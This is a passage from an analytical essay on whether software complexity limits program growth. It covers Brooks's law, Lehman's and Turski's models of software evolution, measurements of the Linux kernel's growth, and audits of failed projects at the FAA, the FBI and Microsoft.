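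The phrase "software crisis" occurs only once in the report, in an editorial comment. According to Haigh, it caught on mainly after the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, another of the Algol dissidents, used it in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972). Dijkstra argued that better hardware had caused the crisis. Machines had become more than a thousand times as powerful, people's ambitions for them had grown in proportion, and programmers were left to close the gap. Vinge later started from a similar observation about hardware and software, but Dijkstra had drawn the opposite conclusion. He thought that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers might be able to build the systems then straining their ability for a few per cent of the effort, and with virtually no bugs.

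Dijkstra, who did most to spread the phrase "software crisis", believed that the problem had a solution and that it was close. He hoped to solve it with mathematical methods of programming and better programmers. Haigh thinks he promoted the idea of a crisis partly to win support for replacing the existing workforce. The problem was still unsolved in 1986, when Brooks wrote *No Silver Bullet*.

According to Haigh's summary, another historian, Nathan Ensmenger, extends the crisis to all kinds of programming, including payroll and accounting, and connects it with a struggle over who controlled programmers. Middle managers could use talk of a crisis to portray computer specialists unfavourably, and software engineering appealed to them because it promised to make programming more like manufacturing. Haigh's *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010) objects that neither the conference nor its crisis looks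 very important from the viewpoint of business programming, where people had been complaining about computers since the 1950s, usually because a computer had failed to meet the organisation's goals.

Haigh's account of the conference is more convincing, because the list of participants supports it. But that doesn't show that business software was healthy, and Kolence's remark about payroll programs isn't strong evidence of it if nobody at Garmisch managed business software. Haigh himself mentions that in 1968 *Fortune*, the *Harvard Business Review* and the consultants McKinsey all gave up on the decade's popular hope of a single computer system that would give a company's managers all their information. So Ensmenger could be right that trouble was widespread, even if the Garmisch conference isn't good evidence of it.

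### Brooks's law

The best-known argument that large teams hinder their own work is in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), which draws on Brooks's time as manager of OS/360 in 1964 and 1965. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He attributed the delay to the extra work of training new people and communicating.

He illustrates the effect of training with a 12-person-month job that three people have four months to finish. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. The five trained people then have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work.

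Hiring has helped so far, because five people can do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed five months. But Brooks concludes in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined, because the manager also has to divide a three-way job into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. This extra work would have to exceed three person-months for hiring to make the project later. That is plausible for a tangled program but less so for a tidy one. Brooks said he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated his law that adding people to a late project makes it later.

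Communication is the more interesting reason, because it appears to limit the size of any team, late or not. Each of *n* people can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs, like the ten payroll rules, but a hundred people form 4,950, or 110 times as many. Brooks wrote that this growth matters only when each part of the task must be coordinated separately with every other part.

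A hypothetical example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week, and any two people whose work is connected must spend half an hour a week talking to each other. The last two columns give the team's output, measured in full-time programmers.

| Team | Pairs | Work done if everyone talks to everyone | Work done if nobody talks to more than eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
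| 10 | 45 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 15.3 | 18 |
| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 36 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 1 | 72 |
| 120 | 7,140 | None | 108 |

If everyone must talk to everyone, a team's output peaks at about 40 people and falls as more are hired. At 81 people, talking takes up the whole week. This would be a ceiling for any program that needed a larger team. The ceiling disappears if nobody has to talk to more than eight others, because each person then loses at most four hours a week, whatever the size of the team.

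The number of possible pairs helps explain Buxton's limit of twenty programmers. He told the conference that he took great care to recruit close personal friends to his software groups, so that communication would be strong "in all directions". That works well for a team of ten, but the number of pairs matters most when everyone talks to everyone else. Perlis instead proposed organising 120 people in three levels so that nobody talked to more than about eight others, which would reduce the 7,140 possible pairs to about 480 at most.

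An organisation chart can't achieve this alone. If a change to one module affects forty others, the people responsible for all forty need to know about it, whoever their managers are. The program has to divide in roughly the same way as the team. At Garmisch, Randell cited Melvin Conway's observation, published that April, that a system tends to take on the structure of the group that builds it, and suggested designing the group with that in mind. Dijkstra made a similar point about dividing the program so that groups had less to tell each other.

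The effort of training newcomers limits how fast a team can grow. In the book's *Notes and References*, Brooks quotes an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Labs that a large project can increase its staff by 30% a year, and that faster growth strains its informal lines of communication. At 30% a year, a team doubles in under three years and grows tenfold in about nine. The industry had been hiring faster than that. Alexander d'Agapeyeff, who ran a British software company, told the conference that a European computer manufacturer often had fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 and probably had 1,000 to 2,000 ten years later, which is growth of at least 35% a year. His figures are for whole companies, not single projects, but those companies must have employed many beginners.

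### What became of OS/360, TSS/360 and Multics

David said that companies had withdrawn from many software projects, but he didn't name them. The three systems that everybody at Garmisch was arguing about are much better documented.

Brooks admitted that OS/360 was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and didn't perform well until several releases after the first. At Garmisch, Ascher Opler of IBM said that its latest release was supposed to make 16 changes and correct 1,074 errors. With a release every 90 days, that meant more than 11 corrections a day, though Hastings thought many of the errors were trivial, perhaps only mistakes in the manuals. If repairs had been introducing new faults as fast as they removed old ones, OS/360 would have stayed unreliable, as the five-person-year rule implied. Yet in a preface from October 1974, Brooks described it as "quite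 reliable, reasonably efficient, and very versatile". He was not a neutral judge of his old project, but in the same preface he took the blame for most of its flaws.

IBM's later mainframe operating systems, MVS and today's z/OS, descend from OS/360 and do far more, so the difficulties of the 1960s weren't a hard ceiling. They may still have been the start of a slowdown, and IBM researchers later looked for one by measuring how OS/360 grew from release to release.

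Complexity was one cause of the early trouble, and Brooks thought the worst flaws were in the control program, where the parts interact most, rather than in the compilers. But he also blamed optimistic schedules and poor estimating methods. Hollis Kinslow, who had recently left IBM, complained that the company had gone from start to finish on both OS/360 and TSS/360 without any test development. He said no engineer would build a bridge of unprecedented span from new materials for a kind of traffic nobody had seen before.

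TSS/360 did stall. Kinslow said that IBM had committed to delivering the system within eighteen months, although its hardware ideas came from two machines, one only a proposal at MIT and the other not quite working yet at IBM's own research centre. IBM let a limited number of customers try TSS/360 from 1967, never made it a fully supported product, and eventually cancelled it. The University of Michigan wrote its own time-sharing system, MTS, for the same model of computer, and people at Garmisch were already listing it among the good systems. Since others succeeded at time-sharing on the same hardware, the stall was confined to IBM's project. We can't tell how much of it was due to complexity, because IBM never tried the project with working hardware and a sensible schedule.

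Multics is the most instructive of the three, because its programmers made it smaller. Its early versions were large and slow, and the system once reached well over a million words. According to David's figures in Naur and Randell, the team cut this to 300,000 by improving the compiler, making better use of experienced programmers and changing the system's strategies, and thought it could remove up to 100,000 more. The programmers spent three person-months on the module that handled requests for data that wasn't in main memory, and made it 26 times smaller and 50 times faster. At least 70% of the code at its peak was therefore accidental complexity, and removing it took much less work than one might expect. David and R. M. Graham, who worked on Multics at MIT, partly credited the decision to write nearly all of the system in a high-level language, which made it easier to understand and rewrite.

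This came too late for Bell Labs, which pulled out in 1969. MIT opened Multics to its users the same year. Honeywell took over General Electric's computer business and sold Multics, and the last installation shut down in 2000. So the project lost one of its three partners because of the delay, but it continued. Some of the programmers who left with Bell Labs later wrote Unix, a much smaller time-sharing system. Unix and its descendants spread far more widely than Multics.

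## Do programs become harder to extend and maintain as they grow?

In the early 1970s, two IBM researchers, Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman, compared successive releases of OS/360. They counted its modules, and *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) reports that they measured complexity as the share of modules that programmers handled in a release. According to Brooks's summary of the results in *The Mythical Man-Month*, the number of modules rose linearly across releases, but the number of modules that each release affected rose exponentially.

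Those two trends can't both continue for long. Suppose a system has 3,000 modules and gains 100 with each release, and that programmers change 300 modules in the first release and 20% more in each release than in the one before. Fifteen releases later, they would have to change every module, so the exponential trend would have to end. Releases might be slow and expensive by then, but the trends don't imply that they would stop.

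### Lehman's laws and Turski's model

Lehman turned observations like these into "laws" of software evolution, and had eight by 1996. He applied them to programs embedded in the world, where using the program changes what people want from it. For example, a payroll program that handles overtime well may encourage a company to offer more kinds of overtime.

Israeli and Feitelson set out all eight laws of software evolution in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*. Under the laws of continuing change and continuing growth, users become less satisfied with a program unless programmers keep adapting it and adding to it. Under the law of increasing complexity, a program becomes harder to evolve as people change it, "unless work is done to maintain and reduce the complexity". Under the fourth law, an organisation's work rate tends to stay constant over a program's life, because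 large organisations find it hard to move staff and change budgets.

If effort is constant and each addition takes more effort than the last, growth has to slow down. The computer scientist Władysław Turski fitted a formula for this to Lehman's data:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + E/(Sᵢ₋₁)²

Here *Sᵢ* is the number of modules in release *i*, and *E* is a constant that represents the effort available for each release. The square comes from counting the possible connections between modules. Robles, Amor and colleagues explain in *Evolution and Growth in Large Libre Software Projects* that *n* modules have *n*(*n* − 1) of them, so a new module may affect more existing ones as the program grows.

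When each gain is small compared with the whole program, we can treat growth as continuous. With *t* counting releases, the formula becomes

dS/dt = E/S²

Multiplying both sides by *S*² and integrating from a starting size *S*₀ gives

S³ = S₀³ + 3Et

Once the program is much larger than it was at the start, *S*₀³ hardly matters, and *S* is roughly the cube root of 3*Et*.

If a program has 1,000 modules and its next release adds 100, *E* is 100 × 1,000², or 100 million. *S*³ then grows by about 300 million per release. Doubling the program raises *S*³ from 1 billion to 8 billion, which takes 7 billion ÷ 300 million, or about 23 releases. The next doubling takes 56 billion ÷ 300 million, or about 187 releases.

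| Modules | Gain in the next release | Releases since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | – |
| 2,000 | 25 | 23 |
| 4,000 | 6 | 187 |
| 8,000 | 1.6 | 1,493 |

With four releases a year, the second doubling would take 47 years, and the third nearly four centuries. A manager would have trouble telling that apart from a ceiling. But growth only slows, because *S* has no upper limit, whereas a fixed team in the simple upkeep model eventually stops adding code. More effort also helps, since at 2,000 modules a team four times as productive could still add 100 modules a release.

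The weak point is the assumption that a new module might affect all the others. If good design limits each module to a few neighbours, the effort per module stays constant and the program grows linearly. More generally, if the effort per module rises in proportion to *Sᵃ*, a constant rate of effort makes size grow as *t* to the power 1/(*a* + 1). Size then grows as the cube root of time when *a* is 2, as the square root when *a* is 1 and linearly when *a* is 0. Faster-than-linear growth requires either a rising rate of effort or less effort per module as the program grows.

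### The growth of Linux

Linux is unusually easy to measure because anyone can download its old versions. Most studies look at its *kernel*, the central program that controls the hardware and shares it among other programs. In *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), Godfrey and Tu measured 96 of the 436 versions released since version 1.0 in March 1994. They expected growth to slow, partly because Linux had less central planning than commercial software and volunteers often prefer writing new code to restructuring old code.

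Instead, growth had speeded up. The size of the development versions closely followed the curve

Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

where *Y* is the number of lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines, and *X* is the number of days since version 1.0. The curve accounts for 99.7% of the variation in size (r² = 0.997). Its slope, 0.42*X* + 252, is the number of lines added per day, which rises from about 250 in March 1994 to about 1,140 in January 2000. Over the same period the curve rises about 17-fold. With constant effort, Turski's formula implies that a program 17 times as large grows about 300 times as slowly.

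A curve fitted to six years of data can easily be wrong about later years. On 30 June 2026, *X* was 11,796, for which the formula gives about 32.3 million lines. Robles and colleagues refitted the curve to versions up to December 2004 and got 0.26*t*² − 322*t* + 195,183, which gives almost the same figure, 32.6 million.

In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology blogger sk used four tools to count the lines in the first release candidate of version 7.2. Godfrey and Tu counted only C files, including the *header files* that hold shared definitions. In 7.2, those files contain 28.0 million lines, excluding comments and blanks. The curve from 2000 overestimates this count by about 15% when extended to more than five times the period it was fitted to.

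The "43 million lines" in news reports is a different quantity. It includes comments, blank lines, documentation and everything else in the kernel's files.

| What sk counted in version 7.2 | Million lines |
|---|---|
| Every line in every file | 43.2 |
| Every line in files that the tools *tokei* and *scc* recognise | 42.6 |
| Every line in files that the tool *cloc* recognises | 40.4 |
| Code only, by *scc* | 32.5 |
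| Code only, by *tokei* | 32.4 |
| Code only, by *cloc* | 30.5 |
| Code only, C and header files, by *cloc* | 28.0 |

Most of the gap between *cloc* and the other two tools arises because *cloc* by default skips the files that describe a computer's hardware to the kernel. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* attributes the 43 million to *cloc*, but sk got that figure only by counting every line in every file. The choice of method can even make the kernel appear to shrink. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes 41.6 million lines for a version four months newer, which is fewer than the 43 million for 7.2. But 31.4 million of those lines are code, about 900,000 more than in *cloc*'s count for 7.2, which is probably the closest match.

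Growth hasn't followed the curve exactly. Israeli and Feitelson examined 810 versions released up to August 2008 and found that the kernel grew faster than linearly until the 2.5 series, then at a nearly steady rate in the 2.6 series. Growth didn't slow after that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025), the line count, including comments and blank lines, doubled between 2015 and early 2025. The curve from 2000 also roughly doubles over that period, from about 15 million to 30 million lines.

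However, even quadratic growth slows in percentage terms. The curve's growth rate falls from about 27% a year in January 2000 to about 6% in 2026. Whether each addition has come to require more work depends on what kind of code people were adding and how many people were adding it.

### Drivers, generated code and more developers

Most of the kernel's code is *device drivers*, which let it operate specific hardware. Godfrey and Tu found that drivers made up more than 60% of the code by 2000. A driver for one network card has little to do with a driver for another, so the thousandth may be no harder to write than the hundredth. Old drivers also stay in the kernel for the few people who still need them, often with little maintenance. Any one computer needs only a few drivers, and Godfrey and Tu estimated that a compiled kernel uses 15 to 50% of the source files.

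For these reasons, Linux is weak evidence about what would happen to an equally large program whose parts all affected one another. But when Robles and colleagues excluded the drivers, they still found faster-than-linear growth in the networking code, the file systems and the code for different processors, as well as in the directories for memory management and the kernel's central functions. Those two directories were small compared with the whole kernel, with no more than about 20,000 lines each in 2004, but they are where one would most expect complexity to slow people down.

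Software also generates some of the code. AMD's graphics driver alone has about 6.35 million lines, roughly 15% of the total in 7.2. It includes long generated lists of *registers*, the numbered locations through which the kernel controls the chip. These lists add many lines but need little thought from maintainers. In a release announcement on LWN, a Linux news site, Linux's creator Linus Torvalds wrote that one such list made up about 45% of the changed lines, and other hardware descriptions another 5%. Drivers made up a bit over half of the remainder, and the "core kernel" about a third of what was left after that. By that rough breakdown, only about 8% of the changed lines were in the core.

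The most important qualification is that the workforce has grown too. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* gives 389 developers for version 2.6.11, released in early 2005, and 1,150 for version 2.6.30 four years later. The number reached 1,825 in July 2017 (Corbet 2017, *Some 4.12 development statistics*) and a record 2,362 for version 7.0 in April 2026 (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*). That is a sixfold increase in 21 years, or about 9% a year.

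The amount of Linux kernel code per developer has barely changed since 2004. The kernel had 4.15 million lines in December 2004, or about 10,700 for each developer who worked on the next release. Dividing the 28.0 million lines in version 7.2 by the 2,362 developers of version 7.0 gives about 11,900. In the upkeep model, a program whose team grows steadily also approaches a constant number of lines per programmer. The figures therefore fit a simple explanation, that Linux kept growing because more people kept joining to write and maintain it.

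If adding code had become much harder, though, each developer should be adding much less. LWN reported that 1,271 developers contributed to version 3.7 in 2012 and that the kernel grew by almost 324,000 lines. That is about 255 lines each. Between version 7.1 and the first release candidate for 7.2, the kernel grew by about 573,000 lines. If as many people worked on 7.2 as on 7.0, that is about 240 lines each. The kernel more than doubled in size between 3.7 and 7.2, so Turski's formula would give fewer than 64 lines each for 7.2 if effort rose in line with the number of developers. Even if half of the 573,000 lines were generated, each developer would still have added about 120.

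This comparison is rough, because a developer can be a full-time employee of Intel or somebody who fixes one spelling mistake. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, followed 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, and found that 36% never contributed to a second release. If the share of occasional contributors has risen, each regular contributor is adding more code than the averages suggest, but if companies have replaced volunteers with full-time staff, an hour's work may be adding less. A proper test would need records of hours worked. The available figures make a slowdown as steep as Turski's unlikely for Linux, but they can't rule out a milder one.

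### Was Linux an exception?

Fast growth is not typical of other open-source programs. Robles and colleagues also examined BSD kernels, which are rivals of Linux, and 18 other large programs. Few grew faster than linearly, and many followed a straight line. However, Israeli and Feitelson mention Stefan Koch's study of 8,621 projects, in which a quadratic curve generally fitted better than a straight line, especially for large projects.

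Neamtiu and colleagues studied nine programs in more detail, using 705 releases that covered a combined 108 years. For each program they fitted a curve in which size grows as time to the power *n*. An *n* of 1 means linear growth, and Turski's model implies an *n* of about 0.33.

| Program | What it does | Lines in first release studied | Lines in last release studied | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
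| Samba | Shares files with Windows computers | 5,514 | 1,045,928 | 2.34 |
| Bison | Generates parts of compilers | 6,873 | 41,165 | 1.65 |
| Sendmail | Delivers email | 25,912 | 87,842 | 0.56 |
| OpenSSH | Provides secure remote logins | 12,819 | 52,284 | 0.43 |
| Bash | Runs typed commands | 36,351 | 93,506 | 0.37 |
| Vsftpd | Transfers files | 6,774 | 15,711 | 0.37 |
| SQLite | Stores data | 17,273 | 65,108 | 0.35 |
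| BIND | Looks up internet addresses | 169,306 | 321,689 | 0.25 |
| Quagga | Routes network traffic | 41,623 | 47,511 | 0.06 |

Seven of the nine programs grew more slowly than linearly, and Bash, Vsftpd and SQLite came close to Turski's cube root. That may be a coincidence rather than confirmation of his explanation, since Turski counted modules and releases, while these curves use lines and days. Samba became by far the largest program and grew fastest, while Vsftpd slowed down at a size that one programmer could maintain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if complexity limited growth. Vsftpd is a small program for transferring files, and it may have slowed down because it already had most of the functions its users wanted.

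Torvalds similarly predicted in 1999 that Linux's growth would slow because people would need fewer new functions from the kernel, not because complexity would get in the way. Israeli and Feitelson concluded that he was wrong about the slowdown, although one of their measures partly supports him. They found that the number of *system calls*, the requests that other programs can make to the kernel, had grown more slowly since 2003. The number of kernel configuration options grew faster and faster.

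The two teams also tested all eight of Lehman's laws.

| Law | What it predicts | Linux, 1994–2008 (Israeli and Feitelson) | Nine programs (Neamtiu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | Programmers must keep adapting the program | Supported | Supported |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless people reduce it | Total rose, average per function fell | Mixed |
| Self-regulation | Growth keeps returning to a steady trend | Possibly supported | Two programs broke it |
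| Constant work rate | The organisation's output stays level | Rate of releases fairly stable | Not supported |
| Conservation of familiarity | Releases don't change more than people can absorb | Held within stable versions, not between them | Not supported |
| Continuing growth | Functions must increase to keep users satisfied | Supported | Supported |
| Declining quality | Quality seems to fall unless people keep adapting the program | Maintainability score improved | Defects per line fell |
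| Feedback | Users, managers and developers all influence growth | Anecdotal support | Not supported |

Only Lehman's laws of continuing change and continuing growth hold up clearly in both studies, and neither law implies a limit. The law of a constant work rate, which Turski's model depends on, fails because Lehman derived it from companies with fairly stable budgets, whereas a successful open-source project attracts more developers.

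The law of increasing complexity is hard to test because, as Israeli and Feitelson point out, it allows for work done to reduce complexity, so both rising and falling complexity would agree with it. They therefore measured complexity directly, by counting the points in each function (a named piece of code that does one job) where the program chooses between alternatives. The median function scored 4 in 1994 and 2 from 2003 onwards, and the share of functions scoring above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15% to about 8%. Both fell mainly because programmers added many small functions. Meanwhile, the number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in the 2.6 series, so a maintainer could run into far more bad code than before, even though it made up a smaller share of the whole.

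The worst function in the kernel reached a complexity score of almost 600. It used a long series of separate cases to choose how to handle each numbered request. In early 2000, developers replaced those cases with a table that listed the action for each number. The score in their version fell to 6, so nearly all of the function's measured complexity had been accidental.

### How much effort goes into upkeep?

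Neamtiu and colleagues cite estimates that maintenance and evolution account for 50 to 90% of the total cost of software. Maintenance includes adding functions after the first release, although figures like these are often quoted as if programmers spent nearly all their time keeping old code working. Version 1.0 of the Linux kernel had about 165,000 lines, counting comments and blanks, so by this definition more than 99% of today's kernel is the product of maintenance.

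Maintenance's share of the total effort also depends on how long people use a program. If a team takes two years to produce the first release and the same team then works on the program for another 18, maintenance accounts for 90% of the effort. The figure is the same whether the team spent those 18 years fixing faults or giving the program ten times as many functions. A program that people abandon after a year has a much lower maintenance share, but that doesn't show that the program was in good condition.

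The share of effort spent on repairs is more informative, because repairs compete with new functions for programmers' time. Estimates of that share vary widely with the method used. Israeli and Feitelson compare a survey in which managers put repairs at 17.4% of maintenance with a study of actual changes to source code, where the figure was three times as high, or about 52%. Boehm's survey gave 21.7%, close to the managers' figure.

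Neither method is clearly right. Managers may not know how their programmers spend the day. Written records may not help either, since one comparison found that change logs left out up to 80% of the changes to the code. Counting changes can also mislead, because a one-line repair and a month's work on a new function may each count as one change. Even if the higher figure is right, almost half of maintenance is other work. For repairs to cause a ceiling, their share would have to rise towards 100% as a program grew, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether it does.

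### Evidence of decay

Long records of changes to a single system are better for this purpose. In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Stephen Eick and colleagues analysed more than fifteen years of changes to a telephone switching system's software, which had millions of lines of code. They called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be. Godfrey and Tu explain that one symptom is that repairs commonly require changes to many files, which suggests that the code is poorly divided into modules. The copied overtime code in the payroll program would cause this symptom.

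Eick's team found that changes to the switching software tended to spread across more files over the years. They described their statistical evidence of decay as "mixed, but on the whole persuasive", and the system's developers agreed with it. The study is probably the best evidence that age and repeated modification make a large program harder to change. The team also found some signs that restructuring the code slowed the decay.

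Software can keep growing as it decays. Neamtiu and colleagues describe a study of another telephone switch, with 10 million lines of code, whose number of modules grew linearly over 20 releases in 21 months. They also did not find that the nine programs they studied themselves became less reliable. The number of known defects per line fell in all nine, and so did the number per change, which is a fairer measure because old code that nobody has touched doesn't lower it. These counts include only defects that people found and reported, so they don't show how many remained hidden.

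Programmers rarely set out to make these programs simpler. In earlier work, Neamtiu and colleagues found that complexity usually fell as a by-product of large redesigns. BIND, for instance, shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000 between versions 9.1.0 and 9.2.0a1 because its developers had completely rewritten two components, without having to replace the rest of the program.

### Does software rot?

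Robin Hanson thinks that software rots. He argues that as people adapt a program to new tools and tasks, it becomes more complex and fragile, until starting again takes less work than changing it further. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees. They may disagree partly because they are looking at different kinds of change, which Hanson's distinction between *architecture* and *content* helps to separate. Architecture is a system's overall structure, and content is the mass of detail that people put into that structure. A new tax rate in the payroll program is content. Paying people daily instead of monthly would probably change the architecture, because many modules may be built around the month as the basic unit.

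Most of Linux's growth seems to be content, such as new drivers. A new driver uses existing connections to the rest of the kernel, so even thousands of new drivers are little evidence of how hard it would be to change those connections. In the nine programs that Neamtiu and colleagues studied, changes to the inside of functions were 15 to 30 times as common as changes to their *interfaces*, the parts that other code relies on. We would expect this pattern whether changing the architecture had become too difficult or the original designers had chosen good interfaces that nobody needed to change.

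Programmers can sometimes repair old structure without starting again, as the rewritten parts of BIND and the kernel's worst function show. According to Godfrey and Tu, the maintainers of the programming language Perl thought in 1999 that its core had become almost unmaintainable, and had begun a massive redesign. One Perl developer said that newcomers needed "indoctrination in all the mysteries" before they could change much without breaking more than they added. The redesign never replaced the old core, which programmers kept improving and still release in new versions.

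Hanson seems right that changes become harder when nobody restructures the code, which is close to what Lehman's second law predicts and what Eick's team found. The long lives of Linux and Perl count against the stronger claim that every program eventually has to be replaced. But researchers who study software growth tend to choose programs that have survived. Neamtiu and colleagues only considered programs that had at least five years of releases and were still actively maintained, so their nine could not include any that had been abandoned after becoming too hard to change.

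## Which large projects failed, and was complexity the reason?

US government auditors provide some of the best evidence about abandoned programs, since they publish details that a private company would usually keep to itself. In his 2007 talk, Vinge pointed to failures at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Each agency was trying to replace an old system it still depended on. If somebody later delivered the same function, the failed project hadn't hit a hard ceiling, and what they did differently may show what had gone wrong.

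### Air traffic control

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to replace the computers and software in its airport towers, in the terminal facilities that handle aircraft near airports, and in the *en-route centres* that handle them at high altitude. It called the project the Advanced Automation System. The FAA also planned to merge more than 230 facilities into 23, according to *Advanced Automation System* (1994), Li's testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. IBM won the main contract in 1988.

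The FAA wanted the key parts to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows roughly three seconds of downtime a year. The software had to carry out hundreds of functions within seconds, detect its own faults and recover from them without losing data. IBM tried to achieve this with a very complicated design. *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that the software for the new en-route workstations had a *volatility* of 100% by 1994, meaning that on average every line needed rewriting once. IBM had almost 2,100 open trouble reports and classed about 800 of them as high priority or worse. In its best demonstration, the software ran on 62 workstations for 49 hours, but the contract called for 210 workstations running continuously.

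The estimated cost of the FAA's air traffic control project tripled from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and GAO's *Air Traffic Control* reports that the FAA expected delays of eight years or more. In 1994 the FAA broke up the five-part project.

| Part | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Communications equipment | Connect en-route centres to radars and weather systems | IBM finished it |
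| En-route workstations | New displays, software and networks | The FAA simplified the design and kept about 40% of the software |
| Terminal system | Similar workstations for terminal facilities | The FAA cancelled it and hired Raytheon to build another |
| Tower system | Portable displays and voice controls for towers | The FAA abandoned it as too expensive |
| Central computers | Replace Host, the main en-route computer system | The FAA cancelled it |

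IBM finished only the least complex part as planned. The inspector general estimated that $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion spent was wasted. That figure is rough because the FAA had kept few records of what it reused, so the auditors had to rely on officials' judgement.

For the parts of the project that survived, the FAA mostly chose simpler designs and commercial products. It also allowed five minutes of malfunctions a year instead of three seconds. Much of the complexity had therefore come from a reliability requirement that the FAA was able to relax.

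The FAA tried again to replace Host in 2002, when it hired Lockheed Martin to build En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM). The first version only had to reproduce Host's functions and add a few more. But after two centres began using ERAM full-time in late 2010, it attached flight data to the wrong aircraft and displayed aircraft that didn't exist. In the first half of 2011, the FAA spent nearly $16 million a month on corrections. One serious fault went undetected for at least a year.

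In March 2015 the FAA finished installing ERAM at all 20 centres and switched off Host, the system it replaced. AIN's *FAA Declares New En Route Automation System Operational* (2015) reports that ERAM cost $2.48 billion, 18% more than the planned $2.1 billion, and had a target date of 2010. Occupational Health & Safety's *DOT Inspector General Auditing FAA's Work on ERAM Outages* (2016) gives the cost as $2.7 billion, which would make the overrun 29%. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2015), ERAM can track 1,900 aircraft at once, whereas Host could track 1,100.

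The FAA did get past the point where the first project failed, but only 32 years after introducing that project in 1983.

### The FBI's case files

In 2001 the FBI launched Trilogy, a programme to modernise its computers, networks and software. The software part, Virtual Case File, was supposed to let agents manage and share investigation records. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in an early 2005 audit that the FBI had finished the hardware and network upgrades, late and over budget. Virtual Case File still didn't work after more than three years and $170 million, and the FBI scrapped it that year. Trilogy cost more than $535 million in total, according to HeraldNet's *$17 million questioned in FBI computer upgrade*.

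Old software caused some of the delay. Route Fifty's *Justice IG* (2002) reports that the FBI had documented its databases so poorly that it had to reverse-engineer their structure. But the new program wasn't especially large. Harry Goldstein's *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2005) puts it at about 700,000 lines. The Linux kernel was six times that size in 2004, though most of its code was separate drivers.

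The FBI had hired a single contractor and used a *waterfall* plan, which fixes the requirements first and then completes the design, programming and testing in order. Niskanen Center's *Sentinel, or the Case of the High Price of Technical Delivery Risk* says this promised predictability but left the project inflexible and out of touch with its users. The FBI then planned to spend another $425 million on a larger project, Sentinel, which began as another big contract with stricter controls and also fell behind. In 2010 the FBI took over the programming with a much smaller team of its own, and agents began using the finished system in July 2012.

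The Niskanen Center's *How the FBI Blew $1 Billion on an Efficiency Project* credits the success to new people with fresh approaches and to the FBI's own technical staff. That explanation suits the center, a think tank that wants to change how the government buys software. But it is hard to blame the failure on the job being too complex, since a smaller team finished it.

### Microsoft restarts Windows

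Companies rarely publish audits of their failures, but reporters learned a good deal about Longhorn, the version of Windows that became Vista. Robert Guth reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2005 that Jim Allchin, who ran Windows, had told Bill Gates in July 2004 that the new version wasn't going to work. It had become so complex that Allchin doubted it would ever run properly. Thousands of programmers had been writing their own pieces, which Microsoft then tried to fit together.

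Microsoft restarted the project that August from the code of Windows Server 2003, a finished product. It dropped an ambitious new system for storing files and began using automatic tests to reject faulty code before it entered the main program. Microsoft released Vista to businesses in November 2006 and to consumers in January 2007, more than five years after Windows XP. Windows 7 followed in 2009.

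Longhorn is a better example of a stall caused by complexity than the government projects, because Microsoft had plenty of money, its own programmers, and no outside customer rewriting the contract. Complexity wasn't the only problem, though. Microsoft had also promised too much, and it got Vista out partly by promising less. The stall ended about two years after the restart.

### Separating complexity from management

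Auditors agreed that the Advanced Automation System went wrong because the plan was too ambitious and the FAA supervised IBM badly and couldn't settle its requirements. The original contract also described the work poorly. Li ruled out two other popular explanations, a shortage of money and the procurement rules. Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested, and the rules mostly governed the stages before IBM won the contract. But the form of the contract probably did some harm, because more than 80% of the money went on work for which the government reimbursed the contractor's costs, so the government carried most of the risk of a bad estimate.

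The changes in requirements were certainly excessive. The FAA and its contractor modified the contract more than 300 times in six years, and FAA officials admitted to the inspector general that the agency had paid little attention to the changes' effect on cost and schedule. The FAA was still undecided about the colours of the displays and the format of *electronic flight strips*, which show controllers each flight's details. Li put the cost of changing the plan for merging facilities at about $100 million, and that of other changes to the en-route workstations at another $100 million. Over the same period, the official estimate for the whole project rose by $1.6 billion.

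The blame can't be divided exactly, because complexity makes other mistakes more damaging. If the customer changes its mind about overtime in a well-divided payroll program, a programmer edits one module, but if the change affects forty modules, it might take months. A manager who underestimates a simple job by half loses a few weeks, but the same mistake on a complex job may delay every team waiting for the result.

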